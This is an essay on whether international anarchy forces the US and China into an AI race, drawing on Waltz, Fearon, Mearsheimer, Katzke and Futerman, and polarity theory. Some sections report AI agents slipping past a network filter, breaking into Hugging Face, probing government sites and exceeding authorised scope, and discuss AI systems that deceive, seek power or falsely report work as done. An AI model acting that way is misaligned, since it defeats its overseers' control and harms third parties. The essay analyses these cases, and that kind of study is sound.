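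## The argument that anarchy forces states into an AI race

People who say that the United States has no choice but to race China to powerful AI usually blame the situation, not the character of either government. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No authority above states can enforce an agreement between them.
2. No state can be sure what another intends, now or in the future.
3. The first state to build a powerful enough AI system may gain a decisive and lasting advantage over the others.
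4. So any state that wants to survive, and is able to race, must do so, whatever its regime.

The claims about enforcement and intentions are old and apply equally to railways and battleships. Only the claim about a decisive lead is specific to AI. The argument depends mostly on this claim, because a state that expected to catch up later would have little reason to cut corners now. The claim is usually about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but some writers apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match humans at most of them.

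### Who relies on which premise

Maurizio Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019) connects AI with offensive realism, the branch of structural realism in which great powers try to gain as much power as they can. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the claim that the first state to reach superintelligence might take over the world.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, relies mainly on the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also wants free societies to prevail. That part of his case belongs to Waltz's second image, since a purely structural argument would support the same advice to Beijing as to Washington.

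Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also start from anarchy and self-help. They think a state that alone possessed superintelligence might overwhelm the rest as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they don't recommend racing for that monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries, by secretly degrading its training runs or attacking its data centres. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. States would still compete in chips, weapons and economic growth, but none would dare seek complete dominance.

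Their recommendation exposes a gap in the argument. If a lead would be decisive, no state can safely let a rival gain it first. But a state could try to prevent that by racing, by sabotage or by a verified agreement. The conclusion that it must race follows only if sabotage and agreement would fail.

The conclusion also implies that every state able to race will do so. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues (2026) think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A defender of the argument could answer that China has fewer advanced chips, or that its leaders don't yet see what is at stake. The second answer would concede that anarchy puts pressure on a government only through its leaders' beliefs.

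### Why anarchy is not enough

Waltz granted that anarchy can't explain why a particular war broke out, but he thought it explained why wars recur. Fearon (1995) doubts even that in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly for both sides, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that gives each about what it could expect from fighting and spares them the cost. Under anarchy they can fight, but that doesn't explain why they would choose to.

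Suppose two states dispute a territory. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 per cent of the territory's value. On average, fighting is worth 50 per cent of the territory to the stronger state and 30 per cent to the weaker. Both would therefore do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 per cent. Fearon shows that such a range exists under very broad conditions, and asks what keeps governments from settling within it.

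One answer is private information. Governments know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its untested army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. Russia made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

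Fearon's other answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some settlement to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it. He imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, and neither can threaten to punish a broken promise, because he would be dead. Fearon thinks few states are in exactly this position. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that they had to attack however the dispute turned out. He thinks it is more common for a declining state to fight a preventive war because it fears what a rising state will do later.

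Preventive war is also the case that fits AI best. Suppose the two states disputing the territory have equal chances in a war today, but one is about to finish an AI system that would raise its chance to 95 per cent. It could then demand the whole territory, because its rival would lose more by fighting than by giving way. It might sincerely promise not to, but nothing would hold it to the promise. If a war today would settle the matter for good, fighting now is worth 40 per cent of the territory to the rival after the losses from fighting, while waiting may leave it with nothing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's answers to superintelligence and argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has finished building it, mostly because of commitment problems.

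Poor information may also be a serious problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, and that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could easily disagree about which was ahead, and both could expect to win a war.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over a prize that seems indivisible, as superintelligence might, are really commitment problems. Two states could agree, for instance, that one would build the system and share the benefits with the other, but the builder might later refuse to share. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a war, but he found this explanation less convincing, because states can usually offer each other something else in exchange.

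Fearon was explaining war, and he accepted Jervis's point that anarchy may well encourage arms races. But arms races are costly too, so his question about why states fail to reach an agreement also applies to them. Anyone who says that anarchy forces an AI race should be able to explain what keeps the two governments from agreeing not to have one. If the obstacle is that neither can see what the other is building, inspections could remove much of it. If the obstacle is that the winner could break its promises without being punished, inspections would help only if they gave the other side enough warning to respond.

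### Whether the lead would be decisive

Fearon took up the premise about a decisive lead thirty years later, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI is unlikely to cancel the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares earlier wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. A state that used AI to multiply its wealth would be much stronger in the earlier kind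 of war, but it could still lose a nuclear crisis.

To escape this condition, a state would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or intercept almost all of them in flight. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same time, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. A hypothetical attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 targets would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per target, the chance of complete success would be 82 per cent, which still leaves almost a one in five risk of nuclear retaliation.

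Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. The other side could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships could not hunt them.

The argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally, and only to interests they would risk a nuclear war to defend. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He also has no answer to an imagined system that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in that case. He adds that racing to build an AI that could do anything physics allows would make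 little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals in many ways but still leave it fearing their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that fear. Fearon's chapter gives good reasons to doubt that AI will bring a strategic monopoly, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will bring subnuclear dominance. Subnuclear dominance may be well worth competing for, but the United States or China could survive without it, so it doesn't support the claim that either must race whatever the danger.

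### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and intent on survival. They argue that, if so, a race defeats its own purpose.

If a state's rivals believe that its project will put them at its mercy, they have a reason to attack before it is finished. The state could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing and the state wouldn't need to race either. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would need vast data centres, and spies reached even the original Manhattan Project. Or the rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close and leave no time for safety. Rivals who can steal the research will also keep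 up, but stopping them from stealing it makes them more likely to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to interfere, but they hope the threat alone will stop a bid for dominance. This depends on both sides agreeing on what counts as such a bid. They therefore recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, let each other see more of their data centres, and build them far from cities.

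Katzke and Futerman also think a race makes people more likely to lose control of the system. If AI improved gradually, other states could catch up or step in, so only a sudden leap would give one state a decisive advantage. But a sudden leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system, and a race would draw money and researchers away from that work. A system strong enough to defeat the armies of great powers would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control.

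A state that avoided both war and loss of control would still have to worry about the few people in charge of the system, who would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The United States might race to protect its democracy from a Chinese superintelligence and then lose that democracy in a coup. An autocrat would also have reason to worry, since the people running his project could overthrow him.

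Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because each would rather hold back if the other does. They accept that a state might still race at some risk to humanity. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will build it. But if an agreement with inspections cut the chance that China would build it to 5 per cent, the same leaders would do better to hold back.

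Katzke and Futerman go too far in suggesting that any non-negligible danger is enough to make both powers prefer restraint. A government that wanted to dominate others, or was confident its engineers could control the system, might prefer to build even if it knew its rival would not. Its situation would then be closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman are also more hopeful about inspections than Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose framework they use. Vaynman and Volpe argued in 2023 that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not closely tied into the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and its product would not yet be in use. But in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues,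 Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, since military and civilian systems are often functionally identical. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what its owners are training there. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less hardware.

Despite these weaknesses, *The Manhattan Trap* and Fearon's 2025 chapter together make a race hard to justify. A nuclear power can survive coming second unless the lead would be decisive, and in that case rivals have strong reasons to attack the project and its builders will have little time to make the AI safe. An advocate of racing therefore has to show that the lead would be decisive, that rivals would fail to stop the project, and that its builders could keep the AI under control.

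### Defensive and offensive realism

Katzke and Futerman assume that states are as cautious as Waltz thought. Scholars now call his theory defensive realism because in it states mainly defend what they have and bids for supremacy usually fail. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, proposed the rival theory of offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that a state can never be sure how much power will be enough, so it is safest when no other state is strong enough to threaten it. Great powers therefore look for chances to gain power relative to their rivals, and would try to dominate the world if it were easier to project power across oceans.

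A defensive realist would probably advise Washington to protect its nuclear forces and computer networks, stay close enough to the lead in AI to keep anyone else from gaining a monopoly, and accept mutual restraint if it could verify that China was complying. An offensive realist could see superintelligence as a way to overcome the obstacles that have so far kept every state from world supremacy, and would advise Washington to get it first. Offensive realists would expect China to reason the same way, so they would put little trust in an agreement.

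Waltz's and Mearsheimer's theories both assume anarchy, uncertainty about intentions and the wish to survive, so a government can't use these assumptions to choose between their advice. Each theory also has trouble explaining part of the historical record. According to Craig, Mearsheimer objected that Waltz has to dismiss the wars of Napoleon and Hitler as reckless mistakes, so his theory describes how great powers ought to behave rather than how they do. But Mearsheimer's own theory has trouble explaining the period since 1945. No two great powers have fought a major war in that time, and the Soviet Union gave up its hold on Eastern Europe while it still had an enormous army and nuclear arsenal. Mearsheimer himself has said that nobody in his or her right mind would start a war that might end in "nuclear Armageddon".

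Craig also cites Jonathan Kirshner, who asks whether the United States or China would really fail to survive if it didn't behave as offensive realism predicts. Both would probably survive as long as they have secure nuclear weapons, so defensive realism gives the better advice while deterrence lasts. But if AI could remove a rival's deterrent without warning, even a defensive realist might favour racing, because other states could no longer combine against the winner.

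### From fear of nuclear war to fear of losing control

Craig traces how Waltz, whose theory implied recurring great-power wars, came to trust nuclear weapons to prevent them. In 1979, Waltz credited the Cold War peace mainly to there being only two great powers, and less to the fear of nuclear war. From the 1980s he gave much more weight to that fear. In a 1990 article he argued that the danger was obvious to everyone, from heads of government to the man on the street, and that leaders in a crisis would simply look for a way out. He knew that governments made plans to fight and win nuclear wars, but he dismissed the plans as folly and judged governments by what they did when war came close. In his debates with the political scientist Scott Sagan, he argued that even radical rulers want a country left to rule. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable.

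Craig agrees that nuclear weapons have made great powers far more cautious, but he points out that Waltz's argument depends on that caution never failing. A single exception could destroy much of the world, even after a century in which leaders behaved as Waltz expected. Sagan stressed that more nuclear states would mean more chances of an accident, however careful their leaders were.

Fear of losing control of AI might restrain governments in a similar way. A ruler who wants to still have a country to rule has as much reason to fear a superintelligence that no one controls as a nuclear war, whether or not he trusts his rivals. But Waltz's argument depended on the danger being obvious. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima and knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. Experts disagree about how hard it would be to control a superintelligence, so a government that wants to build one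 can find some who will reassure it.

A leader can also prevent a deliberate nuclear war by refusing to give an order. AI developers may never face such a clear choice. They could improve a system in small steps that each looked safe, and discover too late that they could no longer control it.

The largest difference is in what a state gains by holding back alone. By not attacking China, the United States gives it no reason to retaliate, but if the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China may still build it and lose control of it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. The article argues that since everyone shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize, the rational move is to ignore the danger. This overstates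 the case, because a catastrophe is no less terrible for a state when its rivals suffer it too. The American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example would hold back if they thought China was unlikely enough to build it. But the article is right that a state has less reason to stop by itself when it fears losing control than when it fears retaliation.

Nuclear deterrence can work without any agreement between governments, but fear of losing control of AI will restrain two rivals only if each has some evidence that the other is holding back. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is closer to nuclear deterrence in this respect. It could deter even a government that was sure it could control its AI, provided its rivals could tell in time what it was building.

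## Competition and imitation: how anarchy is said to constrain actors

Anarchy is the absence of an authority above states, so any pressure governments feel to race under it must come from what other actors do. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz names two ways this happens, socialization and competition. He argues that both make states behave more alike, even when their rulers and beliefs are very different.

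### Socialization and competition

Socialization means that actors adopt the behavior that is normal in their group. Waltz's smallest example of a group is George and Martha, the married couple who fight all night in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* Each provokes the other, and together they create a situation that neither controls. Larger groups ridicule people who flout their customs. Some of these people conform and others leave. Either way, those who remain behave more alike than their characters would suggest.

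Waltz's example among states is the early Soviet Union. When Trotsky took charge of foreign affairs in 1917, he expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the office. By 1922 the Soviet leaders still held their beliefs, but they needed trade and partners, which only other governments could give them. Lenin sent Georgy Chicherin, who dressed and behaved like a traditional diplomat, to a conference in Genoa and advised him to avoid big words. Chicherin made a deal with Germany, the other outcast of the time.

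Waltz uses a market to explain competition. Some firms try to make as much money as they can, some don't try very hard, and some try but are badly run. One of them, through skill or luck, finds a cheaper way to make its product. Customers move to it, and its rivals lose profits and have to copy the method or go bankrupt. As a result, the firms still in business after some years are organised similarly and sell similar products, although nobody planned it.

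States compete in a similar way over the means of fighting. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers and Japan copied its general staff, a body of trained officers who planned campaigns in peacetime. Around 1900 Admiral Tirpitz persuaded Germany to build battleships by arguing that it could challenge Britain at sea only with a fleet like Britain's. Britain and the United States did not copy the Prussian staff, which Waltz explained by saying they were outside the immediate arena of competition. That is plausible but a little too convenient, because copying is counted as support for the theory while any failure to copy can be explained by weaker pressure. To test the theory, a scholar would have to measure the pressure first, for instance by the strength of each country's neighbours, and only then look at who copied.

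### Selection without foresight

Firms in Waltz's market don't have to understand why the successful firm succeeded. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) traces this idea to economists who had found that managers rarely make the calculations that textbooks attribute to them. In 1950 Armen Alchian suggested that economists could ignore the calculations and study which firms survive. Stephen Enke compared surviving entrepreneurs to houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night, which are no cleverer than the flies dying outside. Waltz cites neither economist in his 1979 book, but Rendall considers their influence unmistakable.

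Many later realists dropped this reasoning and simply assumed that states rationally pursue security. Under that assumption, it is an anomaly that the people of the small island of Melos defied Athens in 416 BC, after which Athens destroyed their city. Waltz's version allows for such foolish conduct, since he expected only that imprudent states would suffer for it.

In Waltz's theory, the claim that states "must" race to build powerful AI has to mean that those that hold back will decline or disappear. Whether they would depends on how selection works among states.

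### Whether states die often enough

Selection changes a population only if its members differ, the differences affect which ones survive or grow, and the members keep their traits long enough for the effect to build up.

States certainly differ, but it is less clear that enough of them are eliminated for selection to work. The economist Edith Penrose argued against her colleagues in 1952 that nothing ensures that more firms will start up than can survive, so competition is seldom fierce enough to leave only the best adapted. Her objection applies more strongly to states, because they seldom destroy one another and new states have far outnumbered those that have ceased to exist.

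Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, studied how often and why states die, and found that violent deaths, through conquest and occupation, virtually ceased after 1945. But her later book, *State Death*, points out that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Critics who say that states hardly ever die are therefore right about the period in which AI has developed, but not about the nineteenth century.

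Even in the harsher period, a state's fate often had little to do with its policies. Fazal found only a tenuous link between power and survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, because each rival feared the other would take the land between them and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, asks whether the foreign policies of Switzerland and Sweden were really so much better than those of Belgium and Norway that only Belgium and Norway deserved to fall to Germany.

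State deaths change a population of states slowly. Suppose that half of all states are prudent and half are reckless, and that 0.5 per cent of the prudent states and 1 per cent of the reckless ones die each year. If no new states appear, the prudent ones will make up about 62 per cent of the survivors after a century. If both death rates are ten times lower, as they might be after 1945, the prudent share rises only to about 51 per cent over the same period.

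These figures also depend on the assumption that a state keeps its character for a hundred years. Sweden became a great power through war in the seventeenth century but has not fought a war against another state since 1814. Selection has little time to act on a trait that changes with a new government or a lost war.

Waltz had an answer to objections like Penrose's. In an industry with a few large firms, bankruptcies are rare, but firms still rise and fall, and the same is true of great powers. Rendall thinks this is a good reply, because the great powers shape international politics most. But it replaces survival with rank, and a state may need to act differently to gain rank than to survive. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived while stronger states collapsed. Napoleon and Bismarck did not give their countries the best chance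 of survival, but each made his country dominant in Europe for a time. Rendall concludes that competition for rank favours states with expansionist institutions and beliefs, whereas Waltz expected it to favour states that look after their security.

He adds that leaders also compete inside their own countries. Voters in democracies care a great deal about their safety and tend to remove politicians who risk it, so the spread of democracy encourages caution, even though rivalry between states still favours ambition. Authoritarian great powers face much less of this domestic pressure.

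If he is right, a country that holds back from an AI race mainly risks losing rank, and whether keeping its rank is worth the danger of racing depends on what its government wants.

### Copying without dying

A better practice can spread much faster when states copy it than when the states without it die out. If half of all states start with the better practice, no state dies, and one in twenty of the rest adopts it each year, 82 per cent of states will have it after twenty years.

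Resende-Santos (2007) examined this process in Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all built mass armies on European models. In a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the historian Andrew Kirkendall agrees that these countries wanted to copy Prussia because it had beaten the much admired French army. They had already copied the British navy. Chile hired a German officer to train its army in 1885, and Argentina, which had a border dispute with Chile, brought in German instructors around 1900. Brazil chose a French mission in 1919, after Germany had lost the First World War. All three countries started copying without first being defeated, as each had been on the winning side in its last major war.

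The cases also suggest a way to test Waltz's excuse for Britain and the United States. According to a Chinese article on military imitation, *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, Resende-Santos argues that states copy more when they face greater outside threats. He treats copying as internal balancing, in which a state offsets a rival's power by building up its own strength. The article also describes Colin Elman's study of American and Soviet tank forces between the world wars. Elman found that neorealism explained the two cases somewhat better than a theory about military organisations did, but neither explained them fully. In his revised account, a state's response to a new way of fighting depends on the threat and opportunities that method creates, how much the state knows about it, and how likely war is.

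Elman's conditions are sensible, but they depend on what a government knows and expects, and those are facts about that government. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* raises the same difficulty for the theory as a whole. Unless states must copy to survive, predicting that they will copy requires an assumption about what their leaders want, and Waltz meant to explain states' conduct without one.

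### Which norms actors learn

Socialization creates another problem for Waltz. He describes it as conformity with a group's norms, but his definition of structure contains no norms. Critics have argued that he therefore depends on something he deliberately excluded. The political scientist Alexander Wendt objected in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that Waltz's comparison with economics limits the effects of structure to what states do and ignores its possible effects on what they are and want.

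Chile's army shows why the distinction matters. It copied Prussian training and organisation, which could help it win battles, but also the spiked helmet and the goose-step, which could not. Competition explains the training well enough, but the helmet and the goose-step are easier to explain if Chilean officers had come to believe that a proper modern army looked Prussian.

Waltz could accept that some copying is about prestige and still maintain that dangerous competition determines which models have prestige. Prussia's helmets, for example, became fashionable because Prussia won. But this reply doesn't cover norms of restraint. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Lemke's later book on state survival finds that the norm of sovereignty since 1945 appears to lower death rates for both states and unrecognized territories such as Somaliland. Nuclear weapons and American power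 may explain part of the change. To the extent that the norm explains it, socialization has weakened the competition that was supposed to work alongside it. Socialization does not by itself determine whether a group's members learn to be more ruthless or more careful.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies selection to AI systems themselves. He argues that selection operates wherever things compete and vary, and that companies and armies under competitive pressure will produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He considers countering this by designing the agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

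*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his argument. Many developers build AI systems with different features, and competition determines which features become common. The paper calls a trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans, whatever the system intends. An AI system that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor has behaved selfishly in this sense, because people have less control over how the successor works.

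Selection could be far quicker among AI developers than among states. Developers replace their models within months, and customers can switch as soon as a better one appears. Useful traits also persist, because developers reuse training methods that worked and copy those of their rivals. A company that lets an agent act on its own may offer a faster service than one that requires a person to approve every step. If customers prefer speed, the approvals will tend to disappear.

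But developers and customers do the selecting, so the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Hendrycks writes that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic to others. Dogs are a large exception. They now far outnumber wolves because people fed and bred the animals they found useful and safe to live with. Customers have good reasons to prefer AI systems that are honest with them and stay within their instructions, so a developer that can supply such systems may gain.

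How much this helps depends on what buyers can see. A company will notice an agent that deletes its files, but it may not notice one that reports unfinished work as complete. It also has little reason to reject a system that serves it well but harms somebody else. Competition favours whatever systems buyers reward, and these need not be unconstrained. Hendrycks's prediction is much more convincing where buyers can't detect deception or aren't harmed by it.

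### What developers did in 2026

Developers have copied one another both in adopting restraints and in loosening them. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time. In 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

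Anthropic then made its own policy depend on its rivals. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence of race pressure because Anthropic was known for its caution. It is weaker evidence of selection. Anthropic was growing quickly at the time, so its managers were acting on what they expected to happen to a company that paused alone, not on losses it had already suffered.

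There was evidence on the other side this summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

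In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering the remaining training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the decision to an agent that had slipped past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) said that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By withholding the model, OpenAI selected against the kind of trait that Hendrycks expects competition to favour, but it could do so only because its tests had caught the problem.

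It is hard to tell whether either company lost its position because of restraint. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, placed GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on 7 September, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The shelved model can't explain that change, because OpenAI had never planned to release it before October. The August pauses might have delayed OpenAI's work, but the company has not said by how much, and Anthropic took the lead after pausing some of its own training. There is also no sign that OpenAI's customers left. Axios (2026), citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported a large rise from the more than $40 billion given in press reports in August.

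By early October the broader pause was only about two weeks old, too short to show whether customers or researchers will move to a rival. The motives are also uncertain, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and new laws, and may pause to protect itself. A harder test of the selection argument would be a developer that kept a legal and profitable system off the market for a year, purely to protect other people, while its competitors sold theirs.

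### Markets have governments

Waltz acknowledged a limit to his analogy between markets and international politics. He noted that governments restrict markets with antitrust laws, food and drug standards, and laws against shooting a competitor. States compete with no government above them to impose such rules.

A government can use rules of this kind to change which conduct succeeds in a market. A dairy that waters its milk can undersell an honest one, but the honest dairy has the advantage once inspectors start testing the milk. Similarly, an AI developer that spends three months on safety testing may lose many customers if it tests alone, but few if the law requires its competitors to test for just as long. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Reuters, OpenAI itself called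 for mandatory national rules in September. Several heads of AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down together that month.

National rules would not bind developers in other countries. If American legislators refuse to pass strict rules because they fear that Chinese companies would gain, competition between the two states affects American companies by leaving them without those rules. But the legislators still chose not to pass rules that could have bound every developer in the country.

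## The number of powers, the number of AI developers and stability

If competition makes rivals take risks, the number of rivals may matter. Scholars call the number of great powers in a system its polarity. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar and one with more is multipolar. Under Waltz's definition of structure, little else can vary between anarchic systems, so his theory depends heavily on polarity. In 1964 he argued that the bipolar world of the Cold War was safer than the multipolar Europe before it. In the same year Karl Deutsch, a political scientist at Yale, and David Singer, who had reviewed Waltz's first book, argued the opposite.

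Both sides called their preferred system more "stable", but the word can mean different things. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, counted a system as stable if it was likely to keep its main features, with no nation dominating the rest, most members surviving and no large war. A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. By 1979 Waltz used "stable" mainly to mean that the number of great powers stayed the same. In 1993 he accepted the implication that multipolar Europe had been stable but prone to war, while the bipolar world had been peaceful but less stable. It is clearer to say "peace" when great powers avoid fighting each other and "durability" when their number stays the same.

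### More powers and less attention for each

Deutsch and Singer start from the number of pairs of powers. Each of *n* powers can deal with *n* − 1 others, and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention for each rival, if a power divides it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

With only two powers, the same governments oppose each other in every dispute, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on another. For example, Britain and Russia, whose officers were planning rival railways in 1903, settled their quarrels over Persia in 1907, partly because both had begun to worry about Germany.

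The argument about attention builds on Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, in which each side arms in response to the other. Deutsch and Singer suggest that a government has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it behaves in ways that lead to war. The more powers there are, the less likely any one rival is to get that share.

This argument works better for a quarrel between two powers than for a general arms race. Suppose a power answers every 100 ships that threaten it by building 110. If there are two powers, 100 new ships lead to 110 more, then 121. If there are five, each might assume that only a quarter of a rival's new ships threaten it, and build 27.5 in reply. No single pair gets into a spiral, but the four replies still add up to 110 ships, and to 121 in the next round, so the arms race is just as fast. Governments also don't divide their attention equally.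 Before 1914 the British Admiralty had several foreign navies to consider but focused mostly on Germany's.

In Deutsch and Singer's model, multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, but tight bipolar systems are much less stable in both the short and long run. They hoped that if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, a move towards more powers would allow time to find a more dependable basis for world order.

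### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz thought divided attention was dangerous. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to resist Germany, and each hoped somebody else would bear most of the burden. During the Cold War neither superpower could rely on a third country to deal with the other, so each watched the other closely and responded quickly.

Waltz accepted that two powers that watch each other closely will overreact, as he thought the United States did in Vietnam. He thought this was a smaller evil than miscalculation, because overreacting costs money and leads to limited wars, whereas miscalculating may let a dispute grow into a world war. That is a reasonable judgment about the danger to the great powers, but the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, most of whom lived in neither superpower.

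When there are only two great powers, each also needs its allies less. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and depended on Austria-Hungary, its only reliable ally, so it backed the Austrians against Serbia and went to war alongside them. In 1956, when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal against American wishes, the United States could force them to withdraw because it did not depend on either for its survival.

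Strength is also harder to judge when there are more powers. Waltz pointed out in 2000 that governments in a multipolar system must estimate both how strong other states are and how well their coalitions will hold together. The number of possible coalitions rises much faster than the number of pairs. If every power has to join one of two opposing sides, three powers can divide in 3 ways, five in 15 and eight in 127.

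In the last chapter of *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz added that great powers are more likely to deal with common problems when they are few and very large. A state that receives a large share of the benefit has a reason to contribute even if others don't, and two governments can bargain more easily than eight. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to support him, because the United States and the Soviet Union both worked for it in the middle of the Cold War. But the small number of superpowers was not the only reason they cooperated. Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from limiting the number of nuclear states. The treaty also suited its sponsors because they kept their own weapons.

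### One dominant power

After the Soviet Union collapsed, William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with a single great power could be peaceful and durable. The United States was so far ahead in military, economic and technological strength that no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership. Other large states had less reason to fight each other, because American support would probably decide the result. Geography also helped, because oceans separated the United States from every other major power, whereas a rising power in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours long before it could challenge the United States.

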